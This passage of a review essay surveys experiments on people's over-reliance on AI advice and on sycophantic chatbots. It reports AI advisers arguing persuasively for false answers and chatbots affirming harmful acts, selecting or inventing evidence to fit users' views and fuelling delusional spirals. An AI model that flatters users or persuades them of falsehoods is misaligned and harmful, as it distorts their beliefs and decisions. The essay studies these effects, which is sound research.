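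Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, while paid participants averaged 37.7 and 73.5. The abstract's phrase "nearly doubled" therefore fits the paid group better than the unpaid one. Without AI, unpaid participants' average confidence was close to their accuracy, which was 28%. With AI, it was 66 points above their accuracy.

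### How far payment helped

Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, it reduced the number of questions on which they consulted the AI from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six. In Study 3, which reminded them of the payment before every question, the number fell from 5.3 to 4.5. In each study, payment raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points, which was less than half of the difference in accuracy between them and people without AI.

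Payment had an even weaker effect on declining. Among people with AI, it made no clear difference in Study 2 and raised the rate of declining by 6 points in Studies 3 and 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having an AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this in any of the three studies, because payment had about as little effect on people without AI.

Under these rules, answering pays only when a person is more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, paid participants without AI got 33% right and 46% wrong, which works out to a loss of 1.2 cents per question. Those with AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, a loss of 6.4 cents. The people with AI trusted it too much, but given their average confidence of 73.5, their decision to answer was sensible.

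It is less clear whether participants were wrong to believe the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the result, because the advice was usually bad. But participants did not know that. They were not told that this AI was failing, and their experience with other chatbots may have given them reason to expect good answers. The experiments show that people did not detect the errors, but it would take a further argument to show that they should have.

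### Why wrong advice alone cannot show the net effect

These experiments cannot show whether having an AI makes people more or less accurate overall, because the AI was nearly always wrong and could do little except lower accuracy. The overall effect also depends on how much people gain on the questions the AI gets right.

Suppose that right answers from the AI would have raised accuracy from 27.5% to 90%, a gain of 62.5 points. Wrong answers lowered it by 18.3 points. If *w* is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, it lowers accuracy overall only when

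18.3 × *w* > 62.5 × (1 − *w*),

that is, when it is wrong on more than about 77% of questions. The 90% is invented, but the AI would have to be very poor for any plausible figure to reverse the result.

This calculation treats a wrong answer as no worse than a blank, which the researchers dispute. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, as in their payment rule, the break-even point falls to about 61%. Where an error is far worse than a blank, as it would be for a nurse reading a dosage, even a much more accurate AI could do harm by discouraging people from saying they do not know.

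The calculation also assumes that people treat a wrong answer the same way whether the AI is usually right or usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the advice is mostly correct. They also did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere.

### Learning from an adviser's record

People answering the film questions had no chance to find out that the AI was failing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people do find out. In its four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered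 those five again.

In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

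In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been very unsure about, they switched answers 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half of the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the adviser had lost much of its influence, but not all, after four wrong answers in a row.

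A 61% switching rate is hard to defend. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the answer it doesn't give. Anyone who expected the pattern to continue would have kept their own answer every time.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. They switched about equally often whatever the adviser's record (90%, 88% and 89% of the time).

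Experiment 3 assigned 420 students to receive this feedback or not. The adviser's task on the last question was now much harder, because the participant had already answered that question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants had a conversation with the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

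| | Switched after a record of right advice | Switched after a record of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser's bad record again made no significant difference. With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, but those with the good adviser became very easy to mislead. The one time the good adviser was wrong, two-thirds of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. Their trust was reasonable, because the adviser had been right all four times before. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention raises a similar worry about reliable aids, but these people were still paying attention to the question, since they had just spent time discussing it.

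The failure to learn without feedback looks worse than it is. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. A good adviser agreed with the two right answers, and a bad one agreed with the two wrong ones. Both advisers therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so participants could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments.

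Some participants noticed that the bad adviser was less reliable. In Experiment 2, they followed the good and bad advisers equally often, but afterwards estimated that the bad one had made more mistakes, averaging 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. The students in Experiment 1, who received feedback, followed the bad adviser 61% of the time but then gave it only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability.

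Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers came from an online panel, and all of them received feedback. On the last question, people switched to GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to show that the adviser's record mattered. But the human advisers were other participants, who often knew no more than the person they were advising, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

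The AI had an advantage over human advisers from the first conversation, winning 83% of its disagreements with participants, compared with 50% for the humans. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they see failures, rather than building trust through experience. However, one of their exploratory comparisons suggests that experience also builds some trust. After adjusting for how often the AI was arguing for the truth, a good record seemed to raise its success rate from 74% to 90%.

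### Whether true claims persuade more than false ones

If people can judge an argument on its merits, an adviser should persuade them more often when it is right. In Experiment 1, however, the AI persuaded 76% of people on the last question when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, which is not a significant difference. True claims did have an advantage in Experiment 4, where people were much surer of their first answers. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones. The AI persuaded them 78% and 63% of the time, a difference just short of significance.

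Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments and found that the right answer's advantage over the wrong one depended on how confident people had been beforehand. The advantage was about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 at 90%. It came mainly from people who were already confident in the right answer. Unsure people moved almost as easily towards the wrong answer as towards the right one, and they are presumably the most likely to ask an AI. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

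One-line hints gave the truth no advantage, even with confident participants, so conversation seems to be what exposes a bad argument. Some false positions are hard to defend. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days. When the AI had to argue for the wrong answer, that the starter reaches half its final size on day five instead of day nine, it conceded in 54% of conversations. It conceded in only 4% of conversations overall, but when those are excluded, the pooled advantage for the truth falls just short of significant (p = .053).

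People who called themselves experienced in physics, logic or probability got more answers right at first but were no harder to talk out of them. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly more resistant, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

These rates are probably higher than they would be with an ordinary assistant, because an ordinary assistant does not usually try to persuade people of a false answer, and nobody paid the participants to be accurate. On the other hand, all the participants had committed to an answer before the conversation, which is a form of cognitive forcing, and many still abandoned it.

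### Checking the AI's figures

Much work with AI involves reviewing its output against evidence. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people did this with tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. On each of ten screens, they saw a table and a figure that the AI had supposedly taken from it, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually written the figures. They could measure accuracy on the last seven screens, four of which contained an error.

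The experiment varied three things. Some participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to mark it as wrong. The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the most accurate 10%.

People who had to type a correction missed more errors, as one would expect if they were saving effort, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though there was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. Beck and colleagues emphasise the extra missed errors, but requiring a little effort to object evidently also discourages mistaken objections.

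People who began with three wrong figures were no better at catching later errors than people who began with three right ones. Beck and colleagues think participants may have judged each figure separately. Another possibility is that participants learned nothing from the early errors because nobody told them the figures were wrong, which would match what Jones and colleagues found when people got no feedback. The bonus made no difference either, but it was a weak test of incentives because it was small and only one person in ten would get it.

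People's attitudes to AI mattered more. About 44% of the participants had filled in a questionnaire on these attitudes a week earlier. Those who liked AI and automation more missed more of the AI's errors and were less accurate overall, though they also rejected fewer correct figures. This is a correlation, so liking AI may go along with something else that makes people less careful. The participants who didn't take the questionnaire may also differ from those who did.

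People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with a digit changed and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or row, but 31% of errors that they could spot only by understanding the rules for classifying emissions.

That 31% seems to reflect people's own mistaken understanding of the table rather than deference to the AI. The same kind of mistake seems to have led them to reject a correct figure from a table for the company BlackBerry. The figure was right for a technical reason that few participants knew, and only 21% accepted it. Participants also spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors did not make them pause.

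### Errors on easy and hard tasks

AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern known as the "jagged frontier". Someone who sees an AI fail at an easy task might reasonably wonder what else it gets wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones.

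The study's 577 participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its record, so they did not have to notice the errors themselves. Afterwards, they had several chances to use the AI, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram.

Participants had to bid to use the AI. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the AI. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think using the AI is worth. For someone who expected the AI to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, the best bid was its success rate there multiplied by 50 cents.

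| Failures seen, out of 10 | Worth at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

People bid less after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents across the table, about a third of the 20-cent fall in the AI's value. They also underbid, by far the most when the AI was good, which is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias. Some of the underbidding may come from caution about gambling, or from doubt about their ability to write the instructions, which they had to do themselves.

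Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected a clear difference. They suggest that people mind an odd pattern of errors less if it is easy to see, as it was here. A calculator's inability to hold a conversation, for example, doesn't make people trust it less. In an exploratory analysis, easy failures did put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, once they had seen five such failures.

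### Following a robot that has already got lost

The most dramatic evidence about what happens when people see an AI fail comes from Colin Holbrook's laboratory at the University of California, Merced, which simulates emergencies in virtual reality. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues built the simulation because staging real crises would pose problems (*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*). Hong (2026) describes their latest experiment in *Three in Five Ignored the Exit and Headed into the Fire at a Robot's Word*, an article on the Korean news site Insight.

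About 300 students followed a guide robot through a virtual copy of a real building. The robot took a wrong turn twice and admitted its mistake each time. Then a simulated fire or shooting broke out. In the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt warm air from a heater. The robot announced an emergency and told participants to follow it, and 59% did, passing safe exits and hiding places as they went towards the flames or gunfire. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026) reports the same result.

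When the robot then lost power, every participant fled or hid. They could evidently find safety when they had to decide for themselves, and Hong takes this as a sign that they took the emergency seriously. Those who already liked robots more were more likely to follow it into danger, much as people who liked AI missed more of its errors in the emissions tables. A humanoid robot led 69% of people past the exits, and a non-humanoid one led 49%. In Scott-Sharoni's experiments, people followed a robotic voice more than a humanlike one, so a human shape and a human voice may affect people differently.

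The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about learning from errors. Hong mentions no comparison group whose robot made no mistakes, so we can't tell how many followers, if any, the robot lost because of its two wrong turns. The students also knew that the fire in their headsets couldn't hurt them, and some may have followed the robot because they took its instructions to be part of the experiment. Their fleeing once it lost power is also consistent with that explanation, since they then had no robot to follow.

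Earlier studies share some of these problems, but they make it less likely that the result is a fluke. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a mock fire in a physical building. People followed a guide robot that had already proved unreliable, some of them after the researchers told them it had broken down. In another of Holbrook's simulations, according to UC Merced, more than half of participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes experiments in which a robot's advice swayed people's decisions about whether an armed drone should fire. The advice was random, and the participants had been warned that it could be wrong.

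### Discrimination, learning and incentives

People can tell good advice from bad when they already know something about the question, so they are best at catching errors where they need the AI least, such as a misplaced digit in a table they can read for themselves. They caught almost no errors on the film questions, which most of them knew little about. Carelessness does not explain these misses well, because more care would not have told them what colour the uniform was. It is also hard to rely on users to weigh up each answer, because for many of the questions they bring to an AI, they can judge the answer only by how convincing it sounds.

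People can still learn how often an AI is wrong if they are told. A programmer whose code fails to run gets this feedback within seconds. Someone who asks whether to take a job, or how to word an apology, may never get it. A user's trust in the same assistant could therefore be well judged in one part of their life and unfounded in another. Even when feedback was clear, people adjusted too little, both in their bids for the diagram tool and in their answers after the same adviser had failed four times.

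Money alone had no effect on the people checking emissions figures and a modest effect on the people answering film questions. Shaw and Nave found a much larger effect, but they combined a reward with immediate feedback. Since payment alone did so little elsewhere, the feedback may well explain most of that effect. Higher stakes can make people want to avoid an error, but they don't help people find it. The sums in all of these experiments were small, and nobody has shown how people behave when a wrong answer could cost them a job or a house.

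People follow an AI less when they can see that it is failing, so the defenders of reliance are mostly right that people adjust in the right direction. Their critics have the better case when they argue that people don't adjust enough. Accepting a confident answer about an obscure film is reasonable when the AI has no known record of failure, but it is much harder to justify switching to the answer of an adviser that has just been wrong four times out of four.

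## Whether an agreeable assistant makes views more extreme

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's answer could conflict with the person's own, which gave the person a reason to reconsider. An assistant that agrees gives no such reason, even when it is wrong. Many researchers fear that repeated agreement makes people's existing views more extreme.

Views can become more extreme in several ways, and researchers have measured different ones. Someone who mildly favours stricter gun laws may come to favour them strongly. Someone else may keep the same position but feel surer of it. Two people who lean in opposite directions may end up further apart. These changes can happen separately. A juror, for example, can go from 60% to 95% sure of a verdict without wanting a harsher sentence.

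### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, counted how often 11 language models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. This appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because it matches the average of the results on three kinds of material (48, 51 and 47).

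For general requests for advice, people affirmed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also affirmed the user in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The last set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The models affirmed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. A typical model gave only about 1,430 such replies, so it seems to have clearly endorsed about one harmful act in ten.

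Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how affirmation affects users. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma for which the same forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The sycophantic version affirmed users about as often as commercial models do. The table shows how far the groups given sycophantic replies differed from the others on seven-point scales.

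| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The same difference appeared in what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

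Participants who read a warm, humanlike reply did not differ significantly on either outcome from those who read a neutral, machine-like reply with the same content. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that the effect is about "what the AI tells you about your actions", according to Fortune (2026). Yazan and colleagues, however, found some evidence that a warm style matters for factual questions, perhaps because people have no opinion of their own to defend on such questions.

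Labelling the source did not help either. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it as better and more trustworthy than did those who thought an AI had written it, but both groups were equally swayed, as in some studies of algorithm aversion.

Participants also seem to have had trouble recognising the slant, as they rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said users know that models flatter them but not that this flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. The effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective.

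The main weakness is that everyone received either affirmation or criticism. In the live chat, the average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. Without a group that talked to no chatbot, these ratings can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot made people more self-righteous, the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, but a group with no chatbot would have avoided that problem. The real conflicts also had no independent verdict on who was to blame, so some people may have been right to feel vindicated.

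### How agreeable examples mislead a rational user

It is tempting to put all this down to vanity, but agreement can also mislead someone who reasons well. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a Bayesian user, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. The user has some evidence *d*₀, tells an AI which hypothesis they favour, and receives a new example *d*₁. Their belief in any hypothesis *h* then becomes

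p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ p(*d*₁ | *h*) × p(*h* | *d*₀).

In words, the new belief is proportional to the old one multiplied by how likely the example would be if *h* were true. If the AI draws its examples from the world, a user who sees enough of them will end up believing the hypothesis that fits the world best. A sycophantic AI instead draws them from *h*\*, the hypothesis the user has just stated. If users state each hypothesis as often as their beliefs would suggest, and update as though the examples came from the world, then

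average of p(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = p(*h* | *d*₀).

Users as a group therefore learn nothing on average, even though individual users become more certain.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 users want to know the rule behind number triples such as 2-4-6. They all think "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, so 50 suggest one and 50 suggest the other. The true rule is "any even numbers", and a fifth of the triples that fit it also rise by two.

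The 50 who suggest the narrow rule all see a triple that rises by two, like 8-10-12. Such a triple is five times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so their belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 83%, and a second such triple would raise it to 96%. Of the 50 who suggest the broad rule, 40 see a triple that rules out the narrow one, and 10 happen to see one that rises by two. In total, 60 people are now 83% sure of the narrow rule and 40 are certain that it is wrong, so the average belief in it is still 50%. If the AI had ignored the users' suggestions, 80 of the 100 would have seen the narrow rule refuted.

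Every triple in the example fits the true rule, so checking the AI for false statements would not reveal a problem. The users' only mistake is assuming that the AI chose its examples without regard to what they had said.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and the same kind of puzzle, a variant of a task the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the triple 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The AI then showed them two more triples, and they guessed and rated again after each one. The true rule was that all three numbers were even.

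| How the AI chose its triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. People given random triples were five times as likely to find the rule. Most of them still failed, but their confidence dropped sharply, as it should when a guess has been refuted. The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery, because the discovery rates for triples that fitted the guess and triples that contradicted it did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

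An extra condition suggests that praise was not the main problem. When a chatbot was instructed to validate people enthusiastically, but not told how to choose triples, 11.8% of participants found the right rule, which is no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot's triples may not have been an attempt to please, since Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a guess as a request for examples that fit it. Participants also couldn't ask for a counterexample, as users can in an ordinary conversation.

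### A simulation of spiralling belief

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations. Their user is unsure whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are dangerous. In each of up to 100 rounds, she voices an opinion for or against the claim, and is more likely to voice the side she believes more strongly. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. She updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

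The user starts out 50% sure of the falsehood and counts as having spiralled if she ever becomes 99% sure of it, which takes 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened in 10,000 simulated conversations. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, it happened in half of the conversations, because the chatbot amplified whichever opinion she voiced first. Spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

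In the model, preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made spirals rarer but did not stop them. Suppose the chatbot always picks whichever of two real pieces of evidence better supports the opinion the user voices. When she voices the false opinion, she gets misleading evidence if at least one piece is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. When she voices the true one, she gets it only if both are, which happens 16% of the time. While she is undecided, the average is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, most of the reports she gets support it, and she tends to drift further from the truth. Three misleading reports at the start are enough to take her past that point.

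Chandra and colleagues also tested a suspicious user, who knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and used the conversation to estimate how often hers was being sycophantic. Spirals became much rarer, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, she quickly detected the sycophancy. A chatbot that selected true evidence misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because its slant was harder to detect. Two men whose delusions drew press coverage also came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both continued to spiral.

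The simulation shows that even a sensible user can fall into a spiral. It doesn't estimate how many real people will, because the researchers chose the numbers for illustration and the simulated user gets information only from the chatbot. A friend who disagreed or a search for the original study would stop the spiral.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement strengthens political opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o and rated both again. Depending on the condition, the chatbot validated their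 view, challenged it, discussed gun control without special instructions, or talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after a sycophantic conversation. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of that kind, so the boost to self-image may be short-lived.

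In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some versions of the chatbot offered facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, and the validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. A developer who removed the validation could therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much less polarising.

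### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the broadest experiment so far, which found that ordinary AI advice brought people's decisions closer together. The evidence above had led most experts to expect the opposite. The experiment covered 30 tasks, including dividing money with a stranger, splitting savings between a bank account and a share fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. The researchers used a ready-made set of tasks, so they could not choose the ones most likely to give a striking result.

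Each of the 1,510 American participants completed ten tasks. In each task, they read about a decision and indicated which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The chatbots were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and the more sycophantic ones had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. In tasks with a chatbot, participants began by telling it their leaning and chatted for about three minutes before making their decision.

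The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' main measure, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it also raised opposing ones. One participant was leaning towards taking on many small counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot mentioned the extra earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. The participant had considered doing all 20 jobs and settled on 10.

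The main outcome was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People leaning up moved down by 0.11 and those leaning down moved up by 0.10. Making the chatbot more sycophantic widened the gap again, to a size not significantly different from the gap with no chatbot.

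Part of the 0.22 convergence may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options, and a person who already leans towards one can move only towards the other, so even random changes of mind look like convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with people's certainty about them, the convergence fell to 0.13 but was still statistically significant. The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only task with even weak evidence of divergence was pricing two bags of coffee.

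Two people can converge on a bad decision. But on the tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than with no chatbot. Convergence was also greater in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. Both results suggest that people were learning something from the chatbot.

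Before seeing the results, 249 researchers from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted the effect of the ordinary chatbot. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected it to be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would move people's choices further apart. The survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which probably inflated the 82.3% figure.

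The more sycophantic chatbot made people on each side more confident that the right choice lay in the direction they were leaning, though it did not push their choices apart. It widened the gap in confidence between the two groups by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had no such effect. Someone could therefore send the stranger the same amount as before while becoming less open to the idea that another amount would be better.

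### Subtracting the flattery people expect

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a simple model of how sycophantic advice could bring people together. The AI has its own estimate of the best choice but shifts what it tells each user towards that user's leaning. Call the size of this shift its flattery, β. Users know that AI flatters, so they subtract the amount they expect, β̄, and move part of the way from their first view to what remains. If *w* is the weight they give the advice and Δμ is the gap between two users beforehand, then

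change in the gap = *w* × [2 × (β − β̄) − Δμ].

Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to put into shares. One is inclined to invest $70 and the other $30, so the gap is $40. The AI's own estimate is $50, and each person gives its advice a weight of one half.

| Flattery | Flattery users expect | What the AI advises | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $60 and $40 | $60 and $40 | $20 |
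| $20 | $10 | $70 and $30 | $65 and $35 | $30 |
| $30 | $10 | $80 and $20 | $70 and $30 | $40 |
| $40 | $10 | $90 and $10 | $75 and $25 | $50 |
| $10 | $0 | $60 and $40 | $65 and $35 | $30 |

In the first row, the person inclined to invest $70 hears "$60", subtracts the $10 of flattery they expect, and concludes that the AI's real estimate is $50. Moving halfway from $70 to $50 gives $60. If both the AI's flattery and the users' expectation of it rose to $25, the final choices would be the same. Only unexpected flattery changes the final choices, and it pushes the two people apart only if it exceeds half of the original gap between them. In the last row, users who expect no flattery still converge, but by less.

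The model fits the main results. Participants had probably used chatbots like the ordinary one and knew roughly how agreeable they are, but did not expect the extra flattery of the other version. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more with the ordinary chatbot (0.26 standard deviations) than people who used it less often (0.10), as the model predicts if experience teaches people how much to subtract for agreeableness.

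However, nobody measured how much flattery participants expected, and frequent users may instead give AI advice more weight. That would also explain why the two groups barely differed with the more sycophantic chatbot. If its unexpected flattery was just large enough to cancel the convergence, the gap would stay the same whatever weight people gave the advice. If infrequent users had subtracted too little for flattery, their views should have moved apart in that condition, but they did not.

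People rate sycophantic chatbots as objective, which also fits poorly with the model, since someone who thinks an adviser is unbiased has no reason to correct for bias. They might correct for it unconsciously, as shoppers do when they ignore most of the adjectives in an advertisement. But participants could also have converged without any correction, if the opposing considerations and facts were new to them and they had already thought of the supporting ones. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that opposing considerations carried extra weight and found none, though this evidence is only correlational.

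The model also assumes that the AI's own estimate can be recovered from what it tells the user. In the example, anyone who knows the flattery is $10 can subtract it from $60 to get $50. But if an AI leaves out a fact, the user can't recover it this way. Batista and Griffiths analyse the extreme case, in which the AI's examples depend only on what the user said and contain no independent information. The suspicious user in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues is in between, because she knows the chatbot selects its evidence but isn't sure how often. She does well on average but is still sometimes badly misled.

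### Why the results differ

The four experimental projects compared sycophantic AI with different things, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

| Study | Outcome | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Belief that one was right in a conflict | Critical AI | Higher with sycophantic AI |
| Rathje and colleagues | Political attitudes | A chat about pets; a challenging AI | More extreme and certain with sycophantic AI |
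| Batista and Griffiths | Finding a rule | Random examples | Fewer discoveries and more confidence with an ordinary chatbot |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions in 30 tasks | No chat | Convergence with an ordinary chatbot, no change with a more sycophantic one |

An experiment that compares affirmation with criticism shows that the content of advice matters, but it can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than making up one's own mind. Conlon and Schwardmann agree that sycophancy in the advice matters, since their own more sycophantic version reduced convergence. They also point out that only the chatbots with special instructions, not the standard ones, affected attitudes in the political experiments. The two studies therefore conflict much less on politics than their titles suggest.

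The rule-discovery experiment is the exception, because an ordinary chatbot did harm there. But the experiment compared the chatbot with random examples, which are unusually good evidence in that puzzle. If a group had seen no further examples after 2-4-6, few people in it would have had any reason to give up the idea of numbers rising by two. The harm may have come more from the ordinary chatbot failing to help people than from it misleading them, although it also raised their confidence a little.

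Confidence seems to respond to sycophancy more readily than choices do. It rose with one-sided political conversations and with examples that fitted people's guesses. In the 30-task experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot made people diverge more in how confident they were in their leaning, but not in what they did. How right people feel in a quarrel is also close to a measure of confidence. Researchers could miss this effect if they record only choices, or exaggerate its consequences if they record only confidence.

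The subject also matters because it affects how much the chatbot can add. With a tax bill or an investment, it has the same facts as the user and can do the arithmetic. In a quarrel, it gets only one side of the story, and the most useful thing it could offer is the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention that point of view. The 30 tasks included some moral choices, but the convergence on those was only 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero or from the convergence on the other tasks. Deciding whether to share $3 with a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

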